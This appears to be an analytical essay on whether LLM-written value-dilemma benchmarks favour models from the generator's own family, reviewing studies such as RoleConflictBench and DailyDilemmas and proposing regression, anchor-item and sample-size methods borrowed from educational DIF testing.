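Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

A generator trained on its developer's specification may write dilemmas based on the distinctions in that document. Other models from the same family would then get dilemmas that their specification clearly settles, while a rival would get dilemmas that its own specification leaves unclear. The model from the generator's family would score higher even if both followed their specifications equally well. Comparing a model with itself before and after a change is safer, because a fixed advantage on own-family items would cancel out. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2026) reports such a comparison, in which models' agreement with a target ranking improved by 14 per cent when the system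 prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, included a detailed ordering of values.

A model's answers can also be compared with what it says about itself. In LitmusValues, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings is −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By this measure, Claude does worse than GPT-4o on dilemmas written by the Claude family, although it does better on alpha. A researcher who used only one of these measures could conclude either that Claude has a home-field advantage or that it doesn't.

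These correlations depend heavily on how the researcher asks. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the direct questions and then dropped those replies, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

### Refusing and hedging

The rate of refusal or hedging is the share of dilemmas on which the respondent picks neither action. Familiar phrasing might lower this rate, since several models declined fewer factual questions when the questions were in their own wording. A scenario that supplies the details a respondent needs could also lower it, because the choice then depends on fewer unknowns.

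Forced-choice tests such as LitmusValues can make a model look as if it has settled priorities even when it would avoid choosing if it could. Mahajan and colleagues reran AIRiskDilemmas with "equal" and "it depends" as extra options. Llama models still mostly chose an action, but Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70 per cent of the time, and some small Mistral models avoided a choice in nearly every dilemma.

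Hedging also distorts the other scores. Suppose a respondent has a firm view on 60 dilemmas out of 100 and would toss a coin on the other 40. If it answers everything twice, it agrees with itself 80 per cent of the time. If it hedges on all 40 and the researcher drops the hedged answers, its agreement rises to 100 per cent. If familiar phrasing leads it to hedge on only 10 of the 40, its agreement is 83 per cent. The respondent then looks less consistent on its own family's dilemmas because it answered more of them. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret without the hedging rate.

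### Do longer answers offer a comparable case?

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, used DailyDilemmas, which GPT-4 wrote, so their study might seem to be a second case like LitmusValues. They tested whether the values behind a model's one-word choices match those in its longer answers. In the longer answers, models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, and GPT-4o assigned values to each argument. For the one-word choices, Nair and Wang rated values with TrueSkill, a rating system for team games. It treats the values behind an action as a team, so a value that is often behind the chosen action gains a higher rating than values that only occasionally appear with it.

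The value preferences in the short answers correlated only weakly with those in the long answers. The longer answers agreed with one another more on DailyDilemmas than on OpinionQA, a set of questions from human-written opinion surveys. Nair and Wang infer that models have more stable values in everyday moral situations than on broad social issues.

There are simpler explanations. DailyDilemmas has 1,360 dilemmas, but the study used only 63 questions from OpinionQA, so chance would affect the OpinionQA estimates far more. The list of 301 values also came from DailyDilemmas and may fit the survey questions less well.

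The study can't test for a home-field advantage because its respondents were Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models, with none from the GPT family. If a GPT model had been the only respondent, its greater consistency on GPT-4's dilemmas could easily have been mistaken for a home-field advantage. But models from five unrelated families were also more consistent on those dilemmas on average, so a GPT model would have had to show a larger gain than theirs before the family match could explain any of its gain.

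## What have value-conflict studies found?

The best evidence on dilemmas comes from RoleConflictBench, because two models from different families each generated a version of it. The two generators did about 3 points better on their own versions, where all ten models tested were within 14 points of one another. Smaller models from the same families gained nothing on average. The 3-point gain suggests that the generators had an advantage on their own versions, although the estimate comes from only eight scores and Shin and colleagues conclude that neither generator had one. Other studies of value conflicts used a single generator, or used several and didn't report results separately for each.

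### How RoleConflictBench scores a choice

A role conflict arises when someone has two duties and can fulfil only one. For each of 65 roles, such as grandparent, judge or volunteer, GPT-4.1 wrote a few expectations of people in that role. It then wrote three situations for each expectation, with urgency levels of 1 (routine), 2 (important but able to wait) and 3 (critical). A grandparent's duty to keep in touch might involve an upcoming family holiday at level 1 and a relative in crisis at level 3.

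GPT-4.1 then combined two roles and their situations into a first-person story of 100 to 200 words that stops before the narrator decides. Each role has three urgency levels, so each pair of roles has nine stories, and the 1,546 pairs have 13,914 in total. The respondent must say which role the narrator should put first.

Shin and colleagues don't claim that the more urgent duty is always the right choice, but they use urgency as a yardstick. For each pair of roles, let $p_{\text{high}}$ be how often the respondent chooses a role when its situation is the more urgent one, and let $p_{\text{equal}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$ be how often it chooses that role when its situation is equally or less urgent. The sensitivity score is

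$$S = 100 \times \mathbb{E}\left[(p_{\text{high}}-1)^2 + (p_{\text{equal}}-0.5)^2 + p_{\text{low}}^2\right],$$

where the average is over pairs of roles. A lower score is better. A model that always follows urgency, and splits its choices evenly when urgency is equal, scores 0. A model that always prefers parents to judges, and has a similarly fixed preference in every other pair, scores 125.

Shin and colleagues conclude that all ten models did worse than chance, because they scored between 72.06 and 85.63 and random choice scores 50 in the formula ($0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5$). That baseline is right only if each probability comes from a very large number of stories. Each pair has just three stories in which the first role is more urgent, three in which it is less urgent and three ties. A model that chooses at random will often pick the same role in all three stories of the same kind. This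 adds $0.25/3$ to each of the three terms, on average, and raises the expected score from 50 to 75. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than that, and the worst model, a base version of OLMo2, was about 11 points worse.

A lower score doesn't always mean that a model responded more to urgency. If a model with fixed preferences began choosing at random, its score would fall from 125 to 75, which would look like a 50-point improvement.

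### The same benchmark from a second generator

To check for generator bias, Shin and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two models from each family answered both versions. The last column of the table shows how many points better each model did on its own family's version.

| Respondent | GPT-4.1's version | Gemini 2.5 Flash's version | Gain on own family's version |
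|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | 5.81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | 1.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both versions of the benchmark, and the order of the four models didn't change. Shin and colleagues conclude that self-preference is clearly absent, because a benchmark that favoured its generator would have put GPT-4.1 ahead of the Gemini models on the version it generated. But the unchanged order is weak evidence, since GPT-4.1 could have scored higher on its own version and still ranked below a stronger model.

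Shin and colleagues don't calculate a same-family contrast, but their scores are enough to do so. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads GPT-4.1 by 1.20 points on GPT-4.1's version and by 7.24 on its own. Half the difference between those leads is the contrast:

$$\frac{(73.49-73.26)+(72.06-66.25)}{2} = 3.02$$

The same calculation gives −0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini and Flash-Lite, which wrote neither version. So the models that wrote the stories gained about 3 points, while the other models from their families gained nothing on average. RankJudge showed a similar pattern.

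Nearly all of the 3 points come from one score, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 66.25. If neither small model benefits from its own family's stories, the two can serve as a rough reference for difficulty. They averaged 1.07 points higher on the Gemini version, which suggests it was slightly easier. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was 4.74 points larger than theirs, while GPT-4.1 fell 1.30 points short of their gain. By this measure, both generators have an advantage, but Gemini's is much larger.

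GPT-4.1 scored almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first version and did no better on the second. This counts against the possibility that the Gemini stories convey urgency more clearly and only the stronger models can use it.

### How much of this could be chance?

Shin and colleagues give no margins of error, but the design allows a rough estimate. For a model that chooses at random, a score based on 1,546 pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If all the scores were that uncertain and independent of one another, each contrast would have a margin of error of a little over 2 points. The generators' contrast of 3.02 would then be too large to attribute to chance, but the siblings' contrast of −0.03 would be compatible with a family advantage of up to 2 points.

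The gap between the two contrasts is 3.05 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1. The scores therefore don't firmly establish that the generators gained more than their siblings, although they look like self-advantage without family advantage. The margins are approximate because they treat models' answers as coin tosses and the second version may have been smaller. They would shrink if both versions used the same pairs of roles.

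The scores also change for reasons unrelated to the generator. Shin and colleagues reworded the final question in two ways, one of which was "What would you recommend for me in this situation?" GPT-4.1's score got worse by up to 2.5 points, and its lead over GPT-4.1-mini shrank by up to 2.1. When they told GPT-4.1 that the user was Asian, its score got worse by 6.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over GPT-4.1 grew by 6.0 points between versions, which is larger than the effect of rewording the question but about the same as the effect of describing the user.

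Because there was only one generator from each family, we also can't know whether another Gemini model's stories would have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash as much. The contrast is the best available estimate of a home-field advantage on dilemmas, but results from just one more pair of generators could overturn it.

### What did Gemini rewrite?

The meaning of the 3 points depends on how much of the second version Gemini wrote. The original benchmark was written in three stages: expectations, then situations with urgency levels, then stories. Shin and colleagues say only that they synthesised a second version with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying generator. They call the third stage "story synthesis" and conclude that the benchmark doesn't reward familiarity with a generator's narrative style. This suggests that Gemini may have rewritten only the stories, but the paper doesn't give enough detail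 to be sure.

If Gemini also wrote the situations, it set the urgency levels, which serve as the benchmark's answer key. Gemini 2.5 Flash might then have scored well because the answer key matched its own urgency judgments. Human review may not have corrected for this. Three of the researchers had to unanimously approve every set of situations in the original version, but the researchers mention no such review of the second. If Gemini rewrote only the stories, GPT-4.1 set the urgency levels in both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better because of how Gemini told the stories.

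A new story can also change the stakes while the urgency level stays the same. In one of GPT-4.1's published stories, the narrator is a delivery driver who also wants to watch an election forum. GPT-4.1 started from a package arriving slightly late but on the same day, with an urgency of 1, and a forum streaming now, with an urgency of 2. It then added that the customer is probably waiting for her medication before nightfall. A respondent that puts the delivery first because of the medication gets a worse score, since the formula still uses an urgency of 1 for the delivery.

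The human check on urgency would not have caught this, because its three annotators judged the one-sentence situations rather than the finished stories that the respondents read. They compared the situations in 300 conflicts, and their majority judgement matched the urgency levels 98 per cent of the time. Another generator would have added different details to the stories, and a model may be more likely to add details that match how urgent it rates each duty.

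RoleConflictBench contains some evidence that its urgency levels don't favour the GPT family. Shin and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide, across the full benchmark, which situation was more urgent. They measured agreement with GPT-4.1's levels using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.56 for GPT-5.1, 0.57 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Leaving out ties raised all three to 0.67 or 0.68.

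If GPT models shared a sense of urgency that others lacked, GPT-5.1 should have agreed with GPT-4.1 noticeably more than rival models did. It did not, which counts against a family advantage from this kind of label. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had already rejected situations whose urgency seemed wrong to them, and may have removed the cases on which the families would have disagreed.

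### Whose preferences are in the stories?

RoleConflictBench also ranks roles by how often a respondent puts them first. Shin and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each role's strength from its wins and losses, much as Elo does. They then average the strengths within each of five areas of life and express each average as a share of the total. For GPT-4.1, occupations had 70.3 per cent and family roles 16.3 per cent, while GPT-4.1-mini gave family roles a larger share than occupations. Qwen3 models gave religious roles more weight than other models did.

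Some of these preferences may come from the model that wrote the stories. Among family roles, GPT-4.1's shares were 36.2 per cent for neutral roles such as parent, 34.5 for male roles and 29.3 for female ones. Shin and colleagues attribute the lower figure for women to how the respondent reacts to gender, because the expectations and situations were identical for father, mother and parent. But GPT-4.1 knew whether the narrator was a father or a mother when it turned those situations into stories. It could have made a mother's duties sound less pressing, which might have led any respondent to put them second. Qwen3's instruction-tuned model also favoured male roles, by 57.7 to 42.3 per cent across all areas, but the two models may either share a bias or be reacting to the same stories.

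The Gemini version could have helped to separate these explanations. If the preference for male roles had disappeared in that version, GPT-4.1's stories would have been the likely cause. Shin and colleagues report only the sensitivity score for the Gemini version, so their check doesn't show whether the role rankings depend on the generator.

Each respondent explained its decision by choosing one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, which include benevolence, security, power and hedonism. This avoids one problem with DailyDilemmas, in which the generator decides what each choice stands for. GPT-4.1 named benevolence in 53.6 per cent of its explanations and never named power, stimulation or hedonism. Shin and colleagues conclude that models reduce complicated conflicts to a few safe values. But the stories are about duties, such as comforting a sister or answering a colleague,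 and few of them let the narrator choose pleasure or status, so a human might name much the same values.

The instructions given to the generator can change how consistent a respondent looks. In early trials, GPT-4.1 was given only the names of two roles and wrote stereotyped stories in which doctors nearly always faced life-threatening emergencies and judges were nearly always in court. In three published examples of these stories, the narrator is both a father and a judge, and GPT-4.1 chose the judge every time. When the generator was given specific expectations and situations, GPT-4.1 chose the father in two of three examples, and its choices within each pair of roles became significantly more varied across the benchmark. A researcher who treated consistency as evidence of firm values would have rated the same model higher on the stereotyped stories.

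### Three generators without separate results

*Stress-Testing Model Specs* comes closest to having the data for a larger test. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of its scenarios. All three also answered the scenarios, along with three other Claude models, four other OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Because two Claude models wrote scenarios, researchers could compare how Claude 4 Opus does on its own scenarios and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The results for Gemini and Grok would show which writer's scenarios were harder for every model.

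Zhang and colleagues noticed that the generators differed in style and topic, but they don't report results separately for each one. Claude models wrote about two thirds of the scenarios, so mixing generators only partly reduced their influence.

Splitting the results by generator would not remove all of Claude's influence. The 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues paired came from an earlier study of values Claude expressed in real conversations, so the scenarios o3 wrote also involve conflicts between values observed in Claude. If Claude models handle distinctions between these values more easily, they could have an advantage on every scenario in the set, and comparing the generators would not reveal it.

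Zhang and colleagues say that serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented because safety measures blocked many requests to write about them. Claude 4 Opus had an additional filter that was especially strict about biology, so it may have written fewer biology scenarios than o3, although the paper gives no counts. If so, Claude's high refusal rate on biology would come largely from scenarios that o3 wrote.

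Most of the published findings come from scenarios that Zhang and colleagues selected because the respondents disagreed. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (the answer strongly favours it). Each of the twelve answers was then placed on both scales. Zhang and colleagues kept a scenario if the standard deviation of the positions on either scale was at least 1.5. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 scenarios.

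This rule favours scenarios that divide the models into two camps. If eleven models agree and one differs, the scenario qualifies only if that one is 6 points away, at the opposite end of the scale. If five models differ from the other seven, a gap of 4 points is enough. Five of the twelve are Claude models, so a scenario qualifies fairly easily when the Claude models together disagree with all the others.

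The selection makes differences between developers look larger than they would in a random sample, though it doesn't create them. In the selected scenarios, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. If one generator's scenarios divided the developers' models more often than another's, that generator's scenarios are also overrepresented in the selected set. The paper doesn't report each generator's share after selection, so the mix could be quite different from the original one third each.

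The study also tested OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published specification, but didn't compare failures on scenarios written by o3 with failures on those written by Claude. All five models failed the check on 1.1 per cent of random scenarios, and on 5.1 per cent of those where the OpenAI models had disagreed. Fewer failures on o3's scenarios could indicate a home-field advantage, but o3 could also have written easier scenarios. Ruling that out would also require checking Claude models against Anthropic's principles, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do because they considered OpenAI's specification the only detailed one available to the public.

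Judges from three model families decided whether the answers complied. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1 per cent of the OpenAI models' answers as non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. If o3 had been lenient towards other OpenAI models, its rate should have been much lower than Gemini's. The judging therefore shows little sign of family favouritism by o3, although Claude may have been strict with a competitor's models or strict in general.

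### Studies with a single generator

GPT-4 wrote all the dilemmas in DailyDilemmas, and two of the six models that answered them were GPT models. The study's main text includes no dilemmas written by another model. Chiu and colleagues examined how GPT-4's habits affected the content by sorting the values it had named into categories from several theories. Truthfulness made up more than half of the values that matched one of Aristotle's virtues, and fairness was the most common moral foundation, at 35 per cent. Scores can be adjusted for how common each value is, but this can't correct for how GPT-4 wrote the conflicts. If it tends to make the honest action sound attractive, models will choose honesty too often, however many dilemmas involve it.

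To compare GPT-4's dilemmas with real ones, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and found the three closest GPT-4 dilemmas for each. They judged about half of these 90 dilemmas to be similar to the matching post, which suggests that GPT-4 writes about problems people really have. The comparison doesn't test for a home-field advantage, because no model answered the Reddit posts. If the six models had answered them, the researchers could have checked whether the GPT models stood out more on GPT-4's dilemmas than on the human ones.

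The results contain one small piece of evidence against a large family effect. GPT-4-turbo, which is in the same family as the GPT-4 model that wrote the dilemmas, favoured truthfulness, while Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral neglected it. Llama 3 favoured truthfulness about as strongly as GPT-4-turbo despite having no family connection to GPT-4, so family match alone can't explain the differences between these models.

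Chiu and colleagues also compared models' choices with the principles stated by OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4-turbo decided which values each principle supports and which it opposes, and a Claude model might have interpreted Anthropic's principles differently. Some of the results also depend on very few dilemmas. On OpenAI's principle of protecting privacy, GPT-4-turbo's choices earned 6.0 points for supporting values and 7.5 for opposing ones, so Chiu and colleagues describe a misalignment. If GPT-4-turbo had chosen privacy over transparency in just one more dilemma, the totals would have been 7.0 and 6.5, and it would have appeared to follow the principle.

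In a newer study, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave their generator, GPT-4o, much less freedom. They designed 36 templates around Schwartz's values. In one, a country plans a water project that will secure its dominance over the region but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o chose details from prepared lists, such as a dam or a canal, and turned the template into a question. Because the researchers fixed the conflict and most of the stakes, GPT-4o could influence little beyond the phrasing. Any home-field advantage should therefore be small if familiar wording has as little effect in English as it appears to.

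Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2, on questions written by only one model, but one of their results allows a rough comparison between the GPT models and the others. They asked each model to argue for a value, to decide without taking a side in advance, and to argue against the value, then checked whether its support for the value fell in that order. It did for 19 of 20 model-value combinations (95 per cent) among the GPT models and 74 of 80 (92.5 per cent) among the others. The GPT models therefore had no clear advantage, but nearly every model was close to the maximum, which left almost no room for one to appear.

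GPT-4o also scored the answers, which could have biased the scores. The researchers compared its scores with those of three people and a Qwen model, and all the pairwise correlations were between 0.735 and 0.804. They also subtracted each respondent's average score from all its scores. If GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2 an extra half point on every value, this would remove it. It would not remove a bonus given only on some values, which would change GPT-5.2's value ranking.

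Checking dilemmas with models from the generator's own family doesn't show whether models from other families would interpret them the same way. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote the scenarios, and GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini checked them. The checkers rejected a scenario if its two sides didn't really conflict, if the wording favoured one side, or if the main value they identified on either side differed from the one the generator had been asked to use. This should remove many poor scenarios, but only GPT models have judged the remaining ones to be balanced and clearly labelled. A Claude or Gemini model might judge one side to be much stronger, or identify a different value in it.

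## How can a study test for the advantage?

A study can test for a home-field advantage by having models from at least two families write dilemmas from the same list of conflicts. Respondents from every family then answer all the dilemmas, and the researcher estimates how much more consistent they are on dilemmas written by their own family. Detecting an advantage of 3 percentage points requires roughly 700 to 1,400 dilemmas from each model that writes them. Finding out which family has the advantage also requires dilemmas or respondents from outside the two families.

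### Two sets of dilemmas from the same seeds

The researcher starts with a list of seeds, which are short descriptions of a conflict and the two values at stake. One seed might say that someone has learned in confidence that a flatmate has stopped taking his medication, which sets privacy against care. People should write the seeds or take them from real cases, because seeds from one model family could favour that family in every set. The study then has four steps:

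1. Generators from at least two families each write a dilemma from every seed, using the same prompt.
2. The researcher applies the same filters to every set, and none of the filters depends on how a respondent answers.
3. Each generator answers all the dilemmas, as do at least one sibling of each generator and some models from families that wrote nothing.
4. Every respondent sees each dilemma with the actions in both orders, and a script scores its consistency.

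DevBench is a good model for the first two steps. Kumarappan and colleagues wrote 36 prompts, one for each combination of programming language and type of task, and gave the same prompts to all three generators. After filtering, they kept 87.3 per cent of GPT-4o's items, 87.9 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 88.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's. If they had kept 90 per cent from one generator and 60 per cent from another, the filters could have created or hidden an advantage. For dilemmas, human reviewers who don't know which model wrote the text should also check that both actions are defensible.

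If respondents answer in free text, one judge from outside the tested families should classify all the answers. Kumarappan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate helpfulness because none of their nine respondents came from Google. They hid the respondents' names and had it score each answer separately. An outside judge can still be biased, but some of that bias cancels. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this argument for comparing a model before and after retraining, where a judge's errors cancel if they are the same both times. Similarly, a judge that is lenient towards Claude's answers on every dilemma raises Claude's score on both sets, and the same-family contrast removes that increase. The contrast doesn't remove leniency that appears only when an answer echoes the dilemma's phrasing, and a model may do this more often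 when its sibling wrote the dilemma.

The researcher should also test respondents both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful advice and found that its behaviour changed steadily with the amount of that advice when it answered directly, but hardly changed when it reasoned first. Reasoning could hide a home-field advantage in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

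### The same-family term

The researcher can estimate the advantage with a logistic regression. Let $P_{ri}$ be the probability that respondent $r$ answers dilemma $i$ consistently, and let $g$ be the generator that wrote it. Then

$$\log\frac{P_{ri}}{1-P_{ri}} = a_r + e_g + \delta M_{rg} + u_i.$$

As in the invented two-by-two example, $a_r$ is how consistent the respondent is in general and $e_g$ is how easy the generator's dilemmas are. $M_{rg}$ is 1 if the respondent and generator belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The last term, $u_i$, is how much easier or harder this dilemma is than the generator's others. The regression treats these differences as random draws from a bell curve to account for the way a confusing dilemma will trip up many respondents at once. DevBench's regression had no such term, but Kumarappan and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole items when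 calculating margins of error.

A family match multiplies the odds of a consistent answer by $e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the home-field advantage. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by 1.22, which raises consistency from 80 to 83 per cent, or from 50 to 55, but only from 95 to 95.9. An advantage is therefore hard to detect on dilemmas that nearly every respondent answers consistently.

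To separate self-advantage from an advantage for siblings, the researcher replaces $\delta M_{rg}$ with two terms:

$$\delta_{\text{self}}\,[r = g] + \delta_{\text{sibling}}\,[r \neq g,\ \text{same family}].$$

Each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In RankJudge and RoleConflictBench, the generators gained and their siblings hardly did, which would give a positive $\delta_{\text{self}}$ and a $\delta_{\text{sibling}}$ near zero. A single $\delta$ for the whole family would average the two, so its size would depend on how many siblings the study tested. If each generator gained 4 points and its three siblings gained nothing, the study would report an advantage of about 1 point.

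A researcher can also look for matches between models and dilemmas without specifying the families in advance. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) placed 1,348 models and a set of reasoning questions on a shared map. The closer a model is to a question, the more likely it is to answer correctly, after allowing for its overall ability and the question's difficulty. If dilemmas were mapped this way, a home-field advantage would put models nearer to their own family's dilemmas. But some of the grouping on the reasoning map reflected which answer option was correct, and it shrank when the analysis allowed for models' preferences among the options. Showing each dilemma with its options in both orders helps prevent the same problem.

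### The same problem in school tests

If boys do better than girls on an exam question, they may know more about the subject, or the question may favour them for an irrelevant reason. Test publishers look for the second case by measuring differential item functioning, or DIF. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), a guide from the American exam publisher Educational Testing Service, defines DIF as a substantial difference in performance on a question between people from different groups who have about the same knowledge and skill. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, which is the difference in performance between groups when people are not matched on knowledge and skill.

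In a value study, the groups are families of respondents, and the suspect questions are all the dilemmas from one generator. ETS matches people by their total test scores, while the regression uses $a_r$ to allow for each respondent's general consistency. *autopsych*, a program for analysing school tests, fits a model with a separate term for every combination of group and question. The same-family term, $\delta$, measures what those terms would share across one generator's dilemmas.

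Checking one dilemma at a time would miss a typical home-field advantage. ETS multiplies the log-odds difference by 2.35 and puts a question in its most serious category only if the result is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. A $\delta$ of 0.2 becomes 0.47, which ETS would class as little or no difference. Such an advantage matters because it affects hundreds of dilemmas in the same direction, so the researcher has to estimate it from the whole set.

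A question can show DIF and still be fair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally skilled men do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who ought to know the answer, but it might not be in a test of general knowledge. Similarly, suppose one developer has trained its models to have clear principles on medical confidentiality, and its generator adds medical details to many dilemmas. Its respondents' greater consistency on those dilemmas would be real, and would be misleading only if the study claimed to measure consistency in general.

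Few researchers have used this method to compare model families. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls such work "still nascent". In a closely related study, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests whether benchmark questions behave differently in translation than in English, apart from any overall change in difficulty.

### Whose advantage is it?

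As the invented example showed, two generators and respondents from their two families give only one contrast, so a study can't determine how the advantage is split between the families. Adding more respondents from the same two families doesn't help, because every model from family A has the same relationship to the two generators.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, describe the same difficulty in exams. If every question might favour one group, a researcher can assume either that the group is more able and the questions less biased, or that the group is less able and the questions more biased, and predict exactly the same answers. They choose the explanation with the smallest total bias, which works when most questions are fair. This fails when two equally large sets of dilemmas each favour their own family, because an advantage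 of 10 points for A and none for B gives the same total as 5 points for each.

A study can measure each family's advantage by adding anchor items, which are dilemmas written from the same seeds by people or by a family not under test. In the invented example, A led B by 8 points on A's dilemmas and trailed by 2 on B's. If A scores 79 per cent on the anchor items and B scores 77, A is really 2 points more consistent. A's advantage on its own dilemmas is then $8-2=6$ points, and B's is $2+2=4$. If the anchor scores are reversed, A's advantage is 10 points and B's is zero.

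Some of the models tested may have been trained on the human-written anchor items, as Yuan and colleagues suspected of several models. Writing new dilemmas avoids this but is expensive. One family may also handle human prose better than another, which would make the anchor items unfair. Chen and colleagues note that unsuitable anchor items cause more false alarms and make real bias harder to detect. *Anchor Point Selection*, which compares methods for school tests, reports no settled rule for how many anchor items to use or how to pick them.

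Respondents from a third family can also settle the question, even if their family wrote none of the dilemmas. If they score the same on A's and B's dilemmas, the two sets are equally easy, and A's 6-point gain on its own dilemmas is all advantage. If they score 4 points lower on A's dilemmas, A's advantage is 10 points. A study can use several unrelated respondents this way without anyone writing new dilemmas. But if the third family's developer trained it on text from A's models, it might share part of A's advantage, which would make A's advantage look too small.

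If three or more families both write and answer dilemmas, the regression can estimate a separate $\delta$ for each family. This requires assuming that no family has a particular advantage on another family's dilemmas. Researchers can check that assumption by also including human-written anchor items.

### Why unchanged rankings are a weak test

A model can have a home-field advantage without changing its rank, but some studies compare the order of the respondents on each generator's items and treat an unchanged order as evidence against an advantage. Suppose four models are consistent on 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of one generator's dilemmas. On dilemmas from its own family, the second model rises to 89 per cent, while the others' scores stay the same. It has an advantage of 9 points, yet the order is unchanged and the rank correlation is 1. In RoleConflictBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead likewise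 grew on its own version of the benchmark without any change in the order.

A change in rankings can also look like an advantage when there is none. Two equally consistent models will swap places about half the time between any two sets of dilemmas, whoever wrote them. A study should therefore measure how much the gap between respondents' scores changes from one set to the other, and give a margin of error for that change.

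### How many dilemmas are enough?

Suppose that respondents are consistent on about 80 per cent of dilemmas. In each cell of the two-by-two table, the variance of the score is $0.8 \times 0.2/n = 0.16/n$, where $n$ is the number of dilemmas in the cell. The contrast adds and subtracts four such scores and halves the result, so if the cells are independent its variance is also $0.16/n$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size needed to compare two models. Applied to the contrast, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true advantage of 3 points and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it gives

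$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.16}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

Independent cells would require a separate set of dilemmas for each respondent, 5,600 dilemmas in all. In practice, both respondents answer the same dilemmas, which halves the number to write. It also makes the estimate more precise, because a confusing dilemma lowers both scores, and this effect partly cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If the two respondents' results have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number is further multiplied by $1-\rho$.

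| Advantage to detect (points) | Dilemmas per cell, independent cells | Dilemmas per generator, shared, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 700 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 12,600 | 6,300 |

Measuring one family's own advantage with anchor items takes about four times as many dilemmas in each set, because the calculation no longer averages two families' gains. Researchers also have to check which figure their software reports, because the usual interaction term in a regression is the un-halved difference, which is twice the contrast. An un-halved difference of 3 points is therefore a contrast of 1.5, and detecting it takes 5,600 dilemmas per cell, compared with 1,400 for a contrast of 3. A simulation is safer for designs that a simple formula doesn't fit. *evalci* (2026), a statistics program for language-model tests, includes a simulation for comparing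 two models that accounts for items that are hard for both.

Several versions of one conflict aren't independent dilemmas. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 60 questions but treated the question as the independent unit. Miller calculated that allowing for such grouping tripled the margin of error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage. Suppose a value study uses ten dilemmas from each seed, and the effects of the family match have a correlation of 0.1 within a seed. The study then needs $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as many dilemmas as it would if they were all independent, so adding seeds is usually better than adding versions.

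Asking respondents the same dilemmas again also reduces chance variation, but with diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, getting a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited repeats would cut it by only two thirds. The researcher can skip the repeats if the model answers without reasoning first and its answer probabilities are available. If the model chooses privacy with probability $p_1$ in one order and $p_2$ in the other, its chance of giving the same answer in both is $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Miller advises against making the model always give its most probable answer just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions.

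A study should divide the seeds among several prompts for generating dilemmas. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation from the choice of prompt and judge doesn't shrink as a test gets longer. A study that uses one prompt to generate 10,000 dilemmas might therefore measure the advantage very precisely for that prompt but get a different result with another.

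The number of model families also limits what a study can conclude. With four families, there are 24 ways to pair the generators with the respondents' families, so if matching made no difference, the true pairing would still score highest by luck about 4 per cent of the time. With three families, this would happen one time in six. A study of two or three families can establish that those models have an advantage on those dilemmas, but it provides little evidence about model families in general.

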